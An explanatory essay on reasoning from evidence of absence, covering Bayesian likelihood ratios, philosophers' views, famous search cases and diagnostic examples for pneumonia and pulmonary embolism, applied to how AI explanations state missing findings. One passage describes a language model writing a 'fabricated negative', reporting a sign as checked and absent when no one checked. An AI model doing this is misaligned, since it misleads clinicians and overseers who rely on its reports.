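# How AI explanations should handle evidence of absence

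## What is evidence of absence, and where does it appear in AI explanations?

Evidence of absence is an observation, often a failed search, that lowers the probability that something exists or is the case. Doctors use it to set a diagnosis aside, and historians use it to doubt that an event took place. AI systems use it as well. Give a chatbot the notes on a patient with a bad cough and ask what is wrong, and part of the answer may read: "Pneumonia is unlikely. The patient has no fever and no crackles in the lungs." (Crackles are short popping noises that a doctor can hear through a stethoscope in some lung diseases.)

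The argument is that pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, often causes fever and crackles, and this patient has neither, so the patient probably has something else. How far to trust it depends on how anyone knew that the fever and crackles were missing, which the two sentences don't explain. At least four different sequences of events could have led to the same two sentences.

### Four situations behind the same words

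In the best case, a clinician took the patient's temperature, listened properly to both lungs and found neither sign. Such findings can be strong evidence against pneumonia. Marchello, Ebell and colleagues (2019), in *Signs and Symptoms That Rule out Community-Acquired Pneumonia in Outpatient Adults*, pooled studies that used chest imaging to establish who had the disease. When temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and the lung examination were all normal, a starting risk of 4% fell to 0.4%. That result rests on three studies and applies only to the full set of normal findings. The chatbot's answer mentions just one of the three vital signs and one part of the lung examination, so the 0.4% figure does not apply to it.

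Single signs are much less informative. In their meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Signs and Symptoms for the Diagnosis of Community-acquired Pneumonia*, Ebell, Chupp and colleagues (2020) found that most were unhelpful for diagnosing pneumonia. Arts, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *The diagnostic accuracy of lung auscultation in adult patients*, found that across nine studies examiners heard crackles, for example, in only about 35% of patients with pneumonia. On the pooled figures, hearing no crackles lowers a 4% risk of pneumonia to about 3%.

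A clinician may also have looked, but poorly, for example by taking a single thermometer reading. *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia* gives figures for 107 primary care patients with a lower respiratory infection, 26 of whom had pneumonia on X-ray. Of the patients with pneumonia, 23 had a history of fever, but only 12 had a temperature of 37.8 °C or more at the examination, so judging by the thermometer alone would have given "no fever" for the other 14. Asking the patient has a drawback too, since 51 of the 81 patients without pneumonia also had a history of fever. The chatbot's "no fever" doesn't show whether somebody asked the patient or took a temperature, and these are different findings.

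A clinical note may also record an examination that nobody performed. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the electronic notes of nine trainee emergency physicians with what observers saw during 180 patient encounters. The observers could corroborate 53.2% of the body systems documented as examined and 38.5% of the groups of symptoms documented as asked about. An uncorroborated entry is not necessarily invented, because an observer can miss a quick examination. The counts are also not limited to normal findings. Still, a chatbot that accurately copies "lungs clear" from such a note may be passing on an examination that never took place, and reading the note carefully would not reveal this.

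Finally, the notes may contain no entry for the lungs. The doctor may have listened and heard nothing worth writing down, or may not have listened. A system that reports "no crackles" from the missing entry assumes, without evidence, that the doctor listened. This mistake is much easier to catch than an examination that a doctor recorded but did not perform, because anyone with the notes can see that the entry is missing.

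The same problem arises outside medicine. A research assistant, human or machine, that reports "no prior work" on a topic may have searched well, searched badly or not searched. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 review of liquorice-derived compounds in cancer treatment, addresses this with fixed wording. "Not identified" means the review's own search found nothing, "not reported" means a particular publication lacks the result, and "testable but not yet tested" means nobody has made the measurement. The review treats "not identified" as the only negative claim a search can support, and dates it so that a single earlier paper would refute it.

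### Basic terms

An *expected sign* is an observation that a hypothesis makes likely, as pneumonia makes fever likely. *Absence of evidence* means having no observation that supports the hypothesis, whether or not anyone looked, and it is present in all four situations. A *negative finding* is a report that someone looked for a sign and did not find it. It is evidence of absence when the search was more likely to find nothing if the hypothesis was false than if it was true.

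Usage in the literature varies. The philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses "absence of evidence" only for negative findings, where someone looked for evidence and found none. In one of Stephens's examples, a person who checks the snow around a cabin and sees no bear tracks has some reason to think that no bear has visited. A person who never looks at the snow also sees no tracks, but would have seen none even if a bear had come, and so has learned nothing. Looking doesn't help either if a friend at the cabin habitually covers up bear tracks, because clean snow is then equally likely with or without a bear.

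### The slogan and the dog

People often answer arguments from missing evidence with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against the argument that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has found any. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used it in 2002 about United Nations inspectors' failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

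The earliest known use of the exact wording comes from a dispute among geologists in the 1890s over how foreign boulders had reached England. Brewer recounts it in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* Henry Howorth thought Danish pirates had brought some of the boulders as anchors. He asked where the moraine was, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front, if a great glacier had carried them. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that there was a candidate for the moraine, and that even a missing moraine would not disprove the ice sheet. He credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Goranson (2014), in *completing "absence of evidence*, a message to a mailing list on the history of words, quotes the passage and a very similar phrase that William Sollas published, also in 1895.

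Bell did not follow the slogan in 1897, when he argued that the sea had never covered the land in question because a sea at that height "should have left traces of itself in innumerable localities" and the traces were not there. He considered whether later glaciers could have scraped them away and rejected the idea. His positions are not really inconsistent, because one moraine can easily go missing, while a sea that covered a large area would have left so many marks that some ought to survive.

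The stock counterexample to the slogan dates from the same decade. In Doyle's *Silver Blaze*, a racehorse disappears from its stable at night, and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead on Dartmoor. The police arrest a stranger who had been hanging about the stable. Sherlock Holmes draws attention to "the curious incident of the dog in the night-time". When told that the dog did nothing, he replies that this was the curious incident. Somebody had led the horse out past a watchdog, and the dog had not barked enough to wake the two lads in the loft. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor well, and the visitor turns out to be Straker.

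The dog's silence is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The two lads who heard nothing "are both sound sleepers", as Holmes mentions early in the story. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, adds that the dog could have been asleep, drugged or busy with food, and that the witnesses could have been inattentive or lying. Holmes investigates none of this. His conclusion holds up because of other evidence: a curry that hid the taste of the opium in the guard's supper, a surgical knife in Straker's hand, and three lame sheep on which Straker had apparently practised. Duncan treats the silence as a step towards this stronger evidence, which seems right.

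The story also contains a failed search that misleads. The police examined the neighbouring stables at Mapleton and found nothing to connect the trainer there with the affair. The horse was there, kept in disguise by a man with long practice at such tricks. The police had a real negative finding, since they had looked, but their search was not good enough to find a horse that someone was deliberately hiding.

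### Explaining an absence, and explaining by contrast

Holmes reasons by abductive inference, from observations to the hypothesis that would best explain them. A missing sign can be among the things that need explaining. Brewer's main case is blueschist, a rock that forms when one of the plates of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. Geologists do not find it in rocks from before the Neoproterozoic era, which began about a billion years ago. Some infer that the plates were not yet moving in this way. Others suppose that erosion destroyed the older blueschist, or that conditions on the early Earth prevented it from forming. Each hypothesis would account for the gap, so choosing between them takes further evidence about how the rock forms and survives. Brewer thinks a missing sign is worth taking seriously even when it is weak evidence, because it leads people to investigate those questions.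 "No crackles" also has several possible explanations, including healthy lungs, a pneumonia that produces no crackles, and a stethoscope that was never used.

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", where "this" is called the fact and "that" the foil. If a patient asks why the chatbot suggested bronchitis rather than pneumonia, bronchitis is the fact, pneumonia is the foil, and the absence of signs of pneumonia is a natural answer. If the foil were asthma, a missing wheeze would be more relevant than a missing fever. Brewer cites the philosopher Elliott Sober for the view that testing a hypothesis is itself a "contrastive activity", in which scientists compare it with specified alternatives and not just with its negation. Contrastive explanations can mislead readers, because evidence against the foil does not by itself establish the fact. A patient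 without fever or crackles may have neither pneumonia nor bronchitis.

### Two things that people call an AI explanation

The chatbot's answer consists of reasons that a language model wrote. Researchers also use "AI explanation" for a computed account of which inputs drove a classifier, a program that assigns cases to categories or scores them. A well-known example also involves pneumonia. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues studied models that predict pneumonia risk and that people can inspect. A conference abstract on the work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the method as an improved generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input so that a person can look at them one at a time. It was as accurate as the best neural networks the researchers had trained on the same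 data years earlier. The researchers could also see, as they could not with the networks, that the model had learned that people with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was present in the data, but it doesn't describe what asthma does to the lungs.

A classifier of this type might take fever and crackles as inputs, each coded 1 for present and 0 otherwise. The computed explanation may show that two zeros lowered the patient's score. This can be a correct description of the classifier and still leave open whether anyone examined the patient, because whoever prepared the table may have entered 0 for "absent", "not examined" and "not recorded" alike. The classifier then receives the same number in each case, so no analysis of the classifier can tell them apart.

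Written reasons have a different weakness. When an explanation includes "no crackles", most readers will assume that somebody listened to the patient's lungs. But a language model can produce the phrase because the notes contain it, because the notes have a blank, or because the phrase is common in text about patients with a cough. The result may be a fabricated negative, a statement that someone checked for a sign and found it absent when nobody checked. The phrase also doesn't show that the absence of crackles influenced the answer, since the model might have called pneumonia unlikely even if the notes had recorded crackles.

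To check the written reason, an overseer (the person or system responsible for checking an AI system's claims) has to go back to the notes, and sometimes to the person who made them. Checking the computed account also requires the rules someone used to turn the notes into zeros and ones.

### Three questions for any claim of absence

Whether a sign should be expected can depend on the patient as much as on the disease. In *Clinical characteristics and pathogen analysis of bronchoalveolar lavage fluid in elderly patients*, a small study of people with pneumonia, 30 of 48 patients aged 65 to 74 had fever, but only 14 of 44 patients over 75 did. The absence of fever is therefore much weaker evidence against pneumonia in an 80-year-old than in a 70-year-old, and the chatbot's answer does not give the patient's age.

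To judge whether the search for the fever was adequate, we need to know whether somebody took one reading or several, and whether anybody asked about the days before. For the crackles, we need to know who listened, and to how much of the chest.

A plausible sign and a good thermometer do not show that the search happened. An overseer would need a record of the examination itself, such as a temperature in degrees and the time it was taken.

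## When does a missing sign count against a hypothesis, and by how much?

A single calculation based on Bayes' theorem accounts for how likely the sign was, how good the search was and whether it took place. The theorem updates the probability of a hypothesis before an observation (the prior), using how likely the observation was if the hypothesis was true and how likely it was in general. Let H be the hypothesis and E be looking for the expected sign and finding it. Not-E then means looking and finding nothing.

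### Why a failed search must count

With the bar meaning "given", the theorem reads:

P(H | not-E) = P(H) × P(not-E | H) / P(not-E)

Finding the sign supports H exactly when the sign is more likely to turn up if H is true than if H is false. Because a search either finds the sign or doesn't, finding nothing is then less likely if H is true than if it is false. P(not-E), the overall chance of finding nothing, lies between those two probabilities. The fraction P(not-E | H) / P(not-E) is therefore below 1, so finding nothing lowers the probability of H. An experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also disconfirm it, which Strevens (2008) calls the "risk principle" in *Objective Evidence and Absence*.

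A missing sign can lower the probability of a hypothesis by much less than finding the sign would have raised it. Suppose hypothesis H has a prior probability of 20%, and a search would find the sign in 30% of cases where H is true and never where it is false. The search has a 6% chance of finding the sign, which would raise the probability of H by 80 percentage points, to 100%. It has a 94% chance of finding nothing, which would lower the probability by about 5 points. Weighted by their chances, the two changes cancel out, as they must, because nobody can expect a search to move their opinion in a particular direction on average.

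So a hypothesis can't gain support both from finding a sign and from not finding it. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this to California politician Earl Warren's testimony at a congressional hearing in February 1942. A questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had so far committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested to him that saboteurs were waiting for a coordinated strike. Yudkowsky replies that a secret group might well hold back, but sabotage is even less likely if there is no group.

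Warren noticed that a quiet period slightly raises the chance of a waiting group, but overlooked the larger drop in the chance that any group exists. In a made-up example, there is initially a 20% chance that a group exists, split evenly between an active group, which would certainly have struck by now, and a waiting one, which would not. After a quiet period, the chance of a waiting group rises from 10% to 11.1%, but the chance of an active group drops from 10% to zero, so the chance that any group exists falls from 20% to 11.1%.

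### The size of the effect

The calculation is easier with odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. To update, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of the observation. For a negative finding this is:

likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Sensitivity is the chance that the search finds the sign when H is true. Specificity is the chance that it finds nothing when H is false, so a search that never raises a false alarm has a specificity of 100%. Finding nothing multiplies the odds of H by the ratio (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 nearly eliminates H.

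If the search covers only some of the places where the sign could be, coverage times sensitivity replaces sensitivity:

likelihood ratio = (1 − coverage × sensitivity) / specificity

The table applies this to a hypothesis with a 20% prior and a search with no false alarms.

| Search that finds nothing | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, all places | 0.10 | 2.4% |
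| 30% sensitivity, all places | 0.70 | 14.9% |
| 90% sensitivity, half the places | 0.55 | 12.1% |
| 100% sensitivity, half the places | 0.50 | 11.1% |

As the last row shows, searching half the places cannot bring the probability below 11.1%, however good the instrument, because the sign could still be in the other half. Someone who has already searched half the places with 90% sensitivity gains little by searching them again with a better instrument. Searching the other half at the same sensitivity would lower the probability to 2.4%.

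"Half the places" here means places that together held half the chance of the sign. If the searched half held 80% of the chance, the same 90% search would leave the hypothesis at 6.5%. If it held only 10%, the search would leave the hypothesis at 18.5%, barely below the starting point. A count of folders, databases or square miles is therefore a reasonable measure of coverage only if the sign was about equally likely to be in each.

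False alarms also weaken a negative finding, though less obviously. With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the ratio is 0.125, leaving the hypothesis with a probability of 3.0%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the ratio is 1 and the search provides no evidence. If they add up to less, finding nothing supports the hypothesis. A partial search needs its own specificity figure, because looking in fewer places also gives fewer chances of a false alarm.

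People often find a positive result more convincing than a negative one. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) works out when this is justified, using the example of a test for whether a drug is toxic. If toxicity and safety start out equally likely and the test is informative, a positive result is stronger evidence of toxicity than a negative result is of safety whenever the test's specificity is higher than its sensitivity. For instance, with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result makes toxicity 86% likely, while a negative result makes safety only 69% likely. If the two figures were swapped, the negative result would be the stronger evidence.

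Hahn and colleagues also asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character in a short dialogue should be by an argument. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much bigger difference. Arguments with a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, and those with an unreliable one, such as street interviews, averaged 3.21. So people respond to the quality of the evidence in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't show that they respond by the right amount.

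### "If it were true, I would have evidence"

Most arguments from absence contain no numbers. The philosopher Douglas Walton analyses them through a premise that speakers often leave unstated. His *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) argues against a long tradition in logic that treats every inference from a lack of evidence as a fallacy. On Walton's account, as Stephens sets it out, a sound argument runs: I have no evidence that p; if p were true, I would have evidence that p; therefore p is false. It fails if the second premise is "if p were true, I would *not* have evidence". According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), Walton holds that the good arguments rest on ignorance and also on positive knowledge, which the conditional premise expresses. Examples include negative test results in chemistry and historians' arguments from the silence of their sources.

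This test is useful for checking an explanation such as "there was no matching record, so nobody approved it", because a reader can ask whether an approval would have produced a record. But the premise as stated amounts to a sensitivity of 100%, and Stephens points out that neither version of the conditional is true when evidence is probabilistic.

Putting "probably" into the premise doesn't fix the argument. Suppose a search would find the sign 90% of the time if H were true, and it finds nothing. If H had a prior of 90%, it still has a probability of at least 47%, so "therefore H is probably false" barely follows at best. The missing sign can even support H. If the only rival to H would have produced the sign 95% of the time, finding nothing doubles the odds of H. Walton's premise covers only what would happen if the hypothesis were true, but the likelihood ratio also depends on what would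 happen if it were false.

*The epistemology of absence based inference* (2013) uses the Evidential Equivalence Schema to derive a stronger claim, that if there is no evidence good enough to justify belief in p, that lack of evidence justifies belief in not-p. This can hold where good evidence would nearly always have surfaced, but it fails elsewhere. For example, if a hypothesis has even odds and a search has 30% sensitivity and no false alarms, finding nothing lowers the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 41%, which doesn't justify either believing or rejecting it.

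*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* objects that some arguments from ignorance are cogent even when the conditional premise need not hold. The presumption of innocence looks like an example. A court acquits when the prosecution has not proved its case, whether or not a guilty defendant would have left proof. This rule assigns the burden of proof, and an acquittal under it doesn't make the defendant's innocence probable.

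### Searches that could not have found anything

Stephens replaces Walton's conditional with three conditions under which a failed search lowers the probability of a hypothesis. The hypothesis must be uncertain, since no observation can shift a probability of 1. The sign must be genuine evidence, meaning it is more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. And the reasoner must take everything they know into account.

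The friend who covers up bear tracks, mentioned earlier, shows why Stephens needs the last condition. Tracks are generally evidence of a bear, but for anyone who knows about the friend, clean snow has a ratio of 1. A careful search can therefore be worthless because of a fact missing from the description of the search.

Not looking at the snow also gives a ratio of 1, because the chance of seeing nothing is then about 100% with or without a bear. Stephens gives the example of a drug whose side effects nobody has investigated. The lack of reported side effects is then no evidence that the drug is safe. Strevens likewise excludes fossil-hunting expeditions that haven't reported yet or whose truck broke down on the way to the site.

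Often the person reading a report of "nothing found" can't tell whether anyone looked. That doubt can go into the formula as one more factor. If there is a 50% chance that the search took place, if its sensitivity was 90%, and if the report would say "nothing found" whenever nobody had looked, then the effective sensitivity is 45%. A 20% hypothesis falls only to 12.1%, the same as for a real search of half the places. (This assumes that people were as likely to skip the search when the hypothesis was true as when it was false.)

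A search can also cover everything and still be unable to find the sign. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone pulls a net out of a lake, and every fish in it is more than ten inches long. The holes in the net are so large that any shorter fish would have escaped, so the catch would have looked the same whether all the fish in the lake were that long or only half were. The catch therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis. This is an observation selection effect, in which the method of observing determines what the observer could have seen. If the net were fine and caught ten fish, the lack of short ones would be strong evidence for the hypothesis that all the fish are long, because if half the fish in the lake were short, the chance of catching no short ones would be about one in a thousand.

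The search for Air France Flight 447 had a similar problem. The plane disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon that emits a sound in water. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone and colleagues, 2014) describes how ships listened for the beacons for 31 days, until the batteries should have run out, and heard nothing. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011. In a published discussion of that paper (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh thinks the ships had probably passed over the crash site, though the maps leave some doubt. The beacons had failed, and Welsh argues that the later search team would not have found the plane if it had ruled out the area the ships had covered.

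The ships had good coverage, and *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) says they would very likely have heard working beacons. But there was no reason to be sure that the beacons were working. The analysts had given the French investigators two probability maps, one for working beacons and one for failed ones. A single figure for sensitivity has to average over both possibilities. For illustration, if the ships would have heard working beacons 90% of the time and there was a 70% chance that the beacons worked, the sensitivity was 63%. The same averaging applies to any search that depends on equipment, an index or a colleague that may have failed unnoticed.

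### Adding up several absences

Many missing signs can together lower a hypothesis's probability a lot, even if each is weak evidence on its own. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 20% and ten expected signs are missing, each absence with a likelihood ratio of 0.9. One absence alone would lower the probability to 18.4%. If the absences are independent, their ratios multiply to 0.35, and together they lower it to about 8%.

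Missing signs are independent here if, given whether the hypothesis is true, the absence of one gives no further information about the others. Often they aren't independent. Ten failed searches of ten databases that all index the same journals may amount to one failed search, and then the right figure is 18.4% again. The error grows quickly when the individual searches are good. In the illustrative beacon example, the wreck has a 20% chance of being in the area before the search and an 8.5% chance after one silent pass. Treating ten silent passes as independent would put the chance at about one in 80,000. But there was a 30% chance that the beacons were dead, in which case every pass would be silent. No number of passes can therefore bring the likelihood ratio below 0.3, so the wreck still has a 7% chance of being there.

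Dependence between signs can also make their joint absence stronger evidence than the product of their separate ratios suggests. The geologist Dugald Bell relied on this when he denied that the sea had once covered a large part of the land. In a passage that Brewer quotes, Bell wrote of the traces a sea leaves that "when some of these evidences are wanting, others are sure to be found". Imagine ten possible signs of which exactly one always appears if the hypothesis is true, each as likely as the next. With no false alarms, the absence of any one sign has a ratio of 0.9, as before, but the absence of all ten refutes the hypothesis. The separate ratios therefore don't determine the combined ratio, and anyone who combines them has to state how they assume the signs are connected.

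### Fossils, and the slogan once more

It is odd that so many scientists repeat the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence if failed searches always count for something. Sober examines the slogan using two living species that might share an ancestor. Finding a fossil intermediate between them would support common ancestry, so by the risk principle, failing to find one must count against it. Sober accepts this, but the effect is tiny because fossils form rarely and people find few of them. According to Brewer, Sober thinks people repeat the slogan because they see no harm in treating a small difference as none.

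Suppose an intermediate form certainly existed if the ancestry was common, and had a 50% chance of existing if it was separate. Finding a fossil of that form then doubles the odds of common ancestry, whatever its chance of turning up. If a form that existed has a 1% chance of turning up as a fossil, not finding it barely lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.995. If the chance were 90%, not finding it would multiply them by 0.18. The strength of a failed search therefore depends heavily on how easily the sign survives and comes to light.

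Brewer mentions that palaeontologists believed the coelacanth had been extinct since the Cretaceous because later rocks contained no trace of it, until somebody caught one off South Africa in 1938. Two signs at the same archaeological site can also differ greatly in how informative their absence is. Brewer cites the archaeologist Efraim Wallach for the point that settlements leave large amounts of durable and recognisable material, so a fruitless search for one is quite informative. A lack of symbols is less informative, because a culture may use material symbols and leave no archaeological trace of them, as Stibbard-Hawkes shows in work that *Inferences from absences* (2025) comments on.

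Sober warns that "no intermediates" is usually an incomplete description of what a fossil expedition found, because an expedition that fails to find an intermediate fossil usually finds other fossils. The fuller description may favour either hypothesis. Like Stephens, Sober insists on using all the available evidence, and a list of missing signs always leaves out what the searcher did find.

### Strevens: direction without size

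Strevens accepts the mathematics but suggests that scientists use the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. Evidence is objective, in this sense, to the extent that investigators agree on how strong it is.

Strevens argues from the fossil case. If the intermediate form never existed, everyone agrees that the chance of finding no fossil is about 100%. If it did exist, the chance of finding none depends on where the animals lived, what preyed on them, how their remains might have fossilised, and whether the fossils lie where the expedition dug. Investigators must judge these possibilities for themselves, so each gets a different likelihood ratio. They all agree that the failed search counts against the form's existence, but Strevens regards this agreement as "worthless" without some agreement on how much it counts, because we still wouldn't know whether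 the form probably never existed or whether "we have not looked nearly hard enough".

Strevens argues that uncertainty about fossilisation and discovery doesn't weaken the evidence from a find as it does the evidence from a failed search, even though the probability of a find depends on the same factors. No one can find a fossil of an animal that never existed, so a find shows that the animal existed, whatever the odds of fossilisation were. For common ancestry, the chances of fossilisation and discovery are roughly the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel. In the example above, a find doubled the odds at both 1% and 90%. These chances don't cancel for a failed search. A supporter of the slogan can therefore count finds as scientific evidence and dismiss failed searches, unless a search has covered every possible place. Strevens discusses this under the heading "Heads I Win, Tails We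 Flip Again?" and calls the consequence "rather extreme", interpreting the slogan without endorsing it.

This doesn't contradict the probabilistic view. Strevens has identified its weakest input, the sensitivity of a search that nobody has been able to calibrate. But the conclusion that only the direction remains seems too strong, because people who can't agree on a figure may still agree on a range, and a defensible lower limit on sensitivity is nearly as useful as an exact value. If they agree only that the sensitivity was between 30% and 90%, a hypothesis that started at 20% ends up between 2.4% and 14.9%, so they can't tell whether it is below 5%. Agreeing that the sensitivity was at least 80% would put it below 5% for all of them, even if they disagree about the exact figure.

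The Air France search also shows what search planners would lose by dismissing subjective estimates, since they have to decide where to send the next ship even when people disagree on the numbers. Welsh suggested that data from nine roughly similar situations made such estimates less necessary than the authors believed. The authors answered that they could not reasonably have drawn up their map without the estimates, and pointed out that the US Coast Guard every day uses software that works on Bayesian lines to plan searches for people lost at sea.

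### Brewer: absence as a reason to investigate

Brewer objects that the probabilistic view undervalues absences in fields where nobody could have expected to find the sign. Traces of events billions of years ago are scarce, so on this view their absence should hardly ever matter. Yet geologists argue at length about why there is no blueschist from before the Neoproterozoic era, and Brewer thinks they are right to. On Brewer's Pragmatic View, geologists should act as if the hypothesis that the absence supports were true, because this makes them spell out and test the assumptions that connect the hypothesis to the missing sign.

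Brewer's main example is the geologist Robert Stern, who infers that the plates were not moving in the modern way before then. One of Stern's arguments uses three kinds of evidence: blueschist, other rocks that form under very high pressure, and ophiolites, which are pieces of ocean floor that moving plates have pushed onto land. Erosion affects the three differently, so if it had destroyed most of the older evidence, their abundances should not rise and fall together over time, yet they do. Stern also argues that because signs of plate movement survive from about two billion years ago and from the last billion years, they would have survived from the period in between if the plates had been moving then. Brewer objects to the first argument that some other process, perhaps a single catastrophe, might have destroyed all three kinds of rock equally, and to the second that conditions in the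 middle period might have been unusually destructive.

With both arguments, however, Stern tries to show that the sensitivity is higher than it looks. If the arguments succeed, the evidence would probably have survived, and its absence becomes strong evidence in the ordinary way. If geologists had put the chance of finding surviving traces at 10% and then raised it to 80%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.2. Brewer's objections also fit the probabilistic view, since a catastrophe that destroyed everything would be a common cause of all the absences, like the dead beacons. Brewer similarly notes that an absence becomes stronger evidence when researchers look for other explanations and find none.

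The probabilities don't supply a reason to investigate why a sign is missing, and here Brewer has a point. A ratio of 0.9 means that the absence has changed little so far. Whether to investigate further depends on the resources it would take and how much it could change the ratio. But a geologist can take up a question without first treating the answer as true, so Brewer's advice to "act as if" seems stronger than the case requires. It also carries a risk when the person who acts on a hypothesis is not the one who reads about it. A researcher who finds no earlier work on a question after a quick search may sensibly start on the experiment, but anyone who then reads "there is no prior work" needs to know that the search was quick.

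## How do diagnosis and inference to the best explanation rule out rivals?

A doctor whose patient has a bad cough usually has several diagnoses in mind, and a missing sign may count against one of them and leave the others untouched. The patient also lacks thousands of signs, far more than anyone could write down. Doctors record the few that help to exclude a rival diagnosis and call them *pertinent negatives*. (In explainable AI the same term means a feature whose absence a classifier needs for its output.)

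### Choosing which absences to report

Doctors choose pertinent negatives by first listing rival diagnoses. Loyola University Chicago's *Pertinent Positives and Negatives*, an exercise for medical students, asks them to list at least three diagnoses that fit what they know so far. The list should include common diagnoses and, where the case warrants it, any that threaten life or limb, but not highly unlikely ones. The next step is to ask which signs each diagnosis would probably have produced in this patient, and to look for them.

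Suppose the patient with the cough is also short of breath. Pneumonia and asthma are common. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot stuck in the arteries of the lungs, is rarer but can kill. The absence of fever counts against pneumonia, and the absence of wheezing counts against asthma. It also helps to record that the patient has no swollen leg (the clots usually form in the leg veins), has not coughed up blood and has not had surgery lately, because these absences count against embolism. The absence of a sore elbow isn't worth recording, because a sore elbow isn't a sign of any of the three conditions. Danger matters as well as probability, so a 2% chance of embolism justifies more questions than a 20% chance of a cold.

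Doctors often combine these findings with a scoring system called the Wells rule. It gives points for signs of a clot in the leg, a fast heart rate, recent surgery or bed rest, an earlier clot, coughing up blood, cancer, and the doctor's own judgement that other diagnoses are less likely. A total of 4 or less makes embolism "unlikely". A low score mostly reflects pertinent negatives, and doctors use it to set the starting probability for any test that follows.

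*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models conduct online consultations. For each diagnosis, it lists up to 12 findings that doctors typically use to support the diagnosis or rule it out. A model scores points for collecting listed findings before it commits to an answer, but only those listed for the correct diagnoses count, and a separate measure penalises it for collecting other facts. If the patient has bronchitis, a model may therefore be penalised for asking about leg swelling to rule out an embolism, although a careful doctor would ask. Other measures, such as one for how fast the questions reduce uncertainty, may partly make up for this.

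### One negative result, three patients

D-dimer is a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down a clot, so an embolism normally raises its level in the blood. Infection, cancer and pregnancy also raise it, so a high level proves little. Doctors use the test mainly for its negative results.

*Excluding pulmonary embolism in primary care using the Wells-rule* draws on a Dutch study of 3,306 patients with suspected embolism. It gives a combined sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 56.9% for that study's two laboratory D-dimer tests. A negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.022 / 0.569, or about 0.039, which divides the odds of embolism by about 26. For Simplify, a quicker bedside test, the paper gives a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 62%, so a negative result divides the odds by only about 5.

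*Deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism* reports that 2.2% of low-risk patients and 13.6% of intermediate-risk patients had an embolism. These are the starting risks used below. The 50% starting risk for a high-risk patient is an illustration.

| Risk before the test | After a negative laboratory test | After a negative bedside test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (low) | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 13.6% (intermediate) | 0.6% | 3.2% |
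| 50% (high) | 3.7% | 17% |

Whether a remaining risk is low enough depends on the harm of missing an embolism and the harm and cost of a scan. *Diagnosis and treatment of pulmonary embolism*, a 2013 review, reports that untreated patients with a negative D-dimer and a low or intermediate starting probability had a 1% risk of a clot over the next three months. If a 1% risk is acceptable, a negative laboratory test rules out embolism in patients whose starting probability is below about 21%, while a negative bedside test does so only below about 5%. The high-risk patient still has a 1 in 27 chance of an embolism after a negative laboratory test, and needs a scan.

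The review likewise concludes that a negative result does not exclude embolism when the clinical probability is high. A 2019 guideline from European nuclear medicine specialists, the *EANM guideline for ventilation/perfusion single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT)*, states that the test has "no discriminating power" in such patients and that doctors should not measure their D-dimer. "No discriminating power" seems too strong, since a drop from 50% to 3.7% is large, but the advice makes sense because these patients need a scan whatever the result.

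Data from patients show the same pattern. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, a 2022 meta-analysis, compared strategies that combine a clinical score with D-dimer. The strategies missed embolism more often in groups where it was more common. Among patients in hospitals and nursing homes, the failure rate ranged from 1.7% to 5.1% depending on the strategy, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

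### When a sensitive test fails to rule out

Medical students learn the mnemonic "SnNout" for tests like this one: if a test has high *Sn* (sensitivity), a *N*egative result rules the disease *out*. A sensitive test rarely misses the disease, so a negative result would be surprising if the patient had it. The mnemonic fails for the high-risk patient above because it leaves out the starting risk.

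It also leaves out specificity. In a patient with a 20% risk, a negative result on a test with 98% sensitivity lowers the risk to 0.9% if specificity is 57%, but only to about 5% if specificity is 10%.

The published sensitivity may also be wrong for the patient. According to the EANM guideline, D-dimer can be negative when an embolism is old. Since good tests miss few cases, estimates of their sensitivity rest on few misses. In *Deep vein thrombosis and pulmonary embolism*, the test missed one embolism in a group of 775 patients, giving a sensitivity of 98.7% (95% confidence interval 93.2% to 100%). The test would miss about 1 embolism in 77 at the point estimate and about 1 in 15 at the bottom of the interval.

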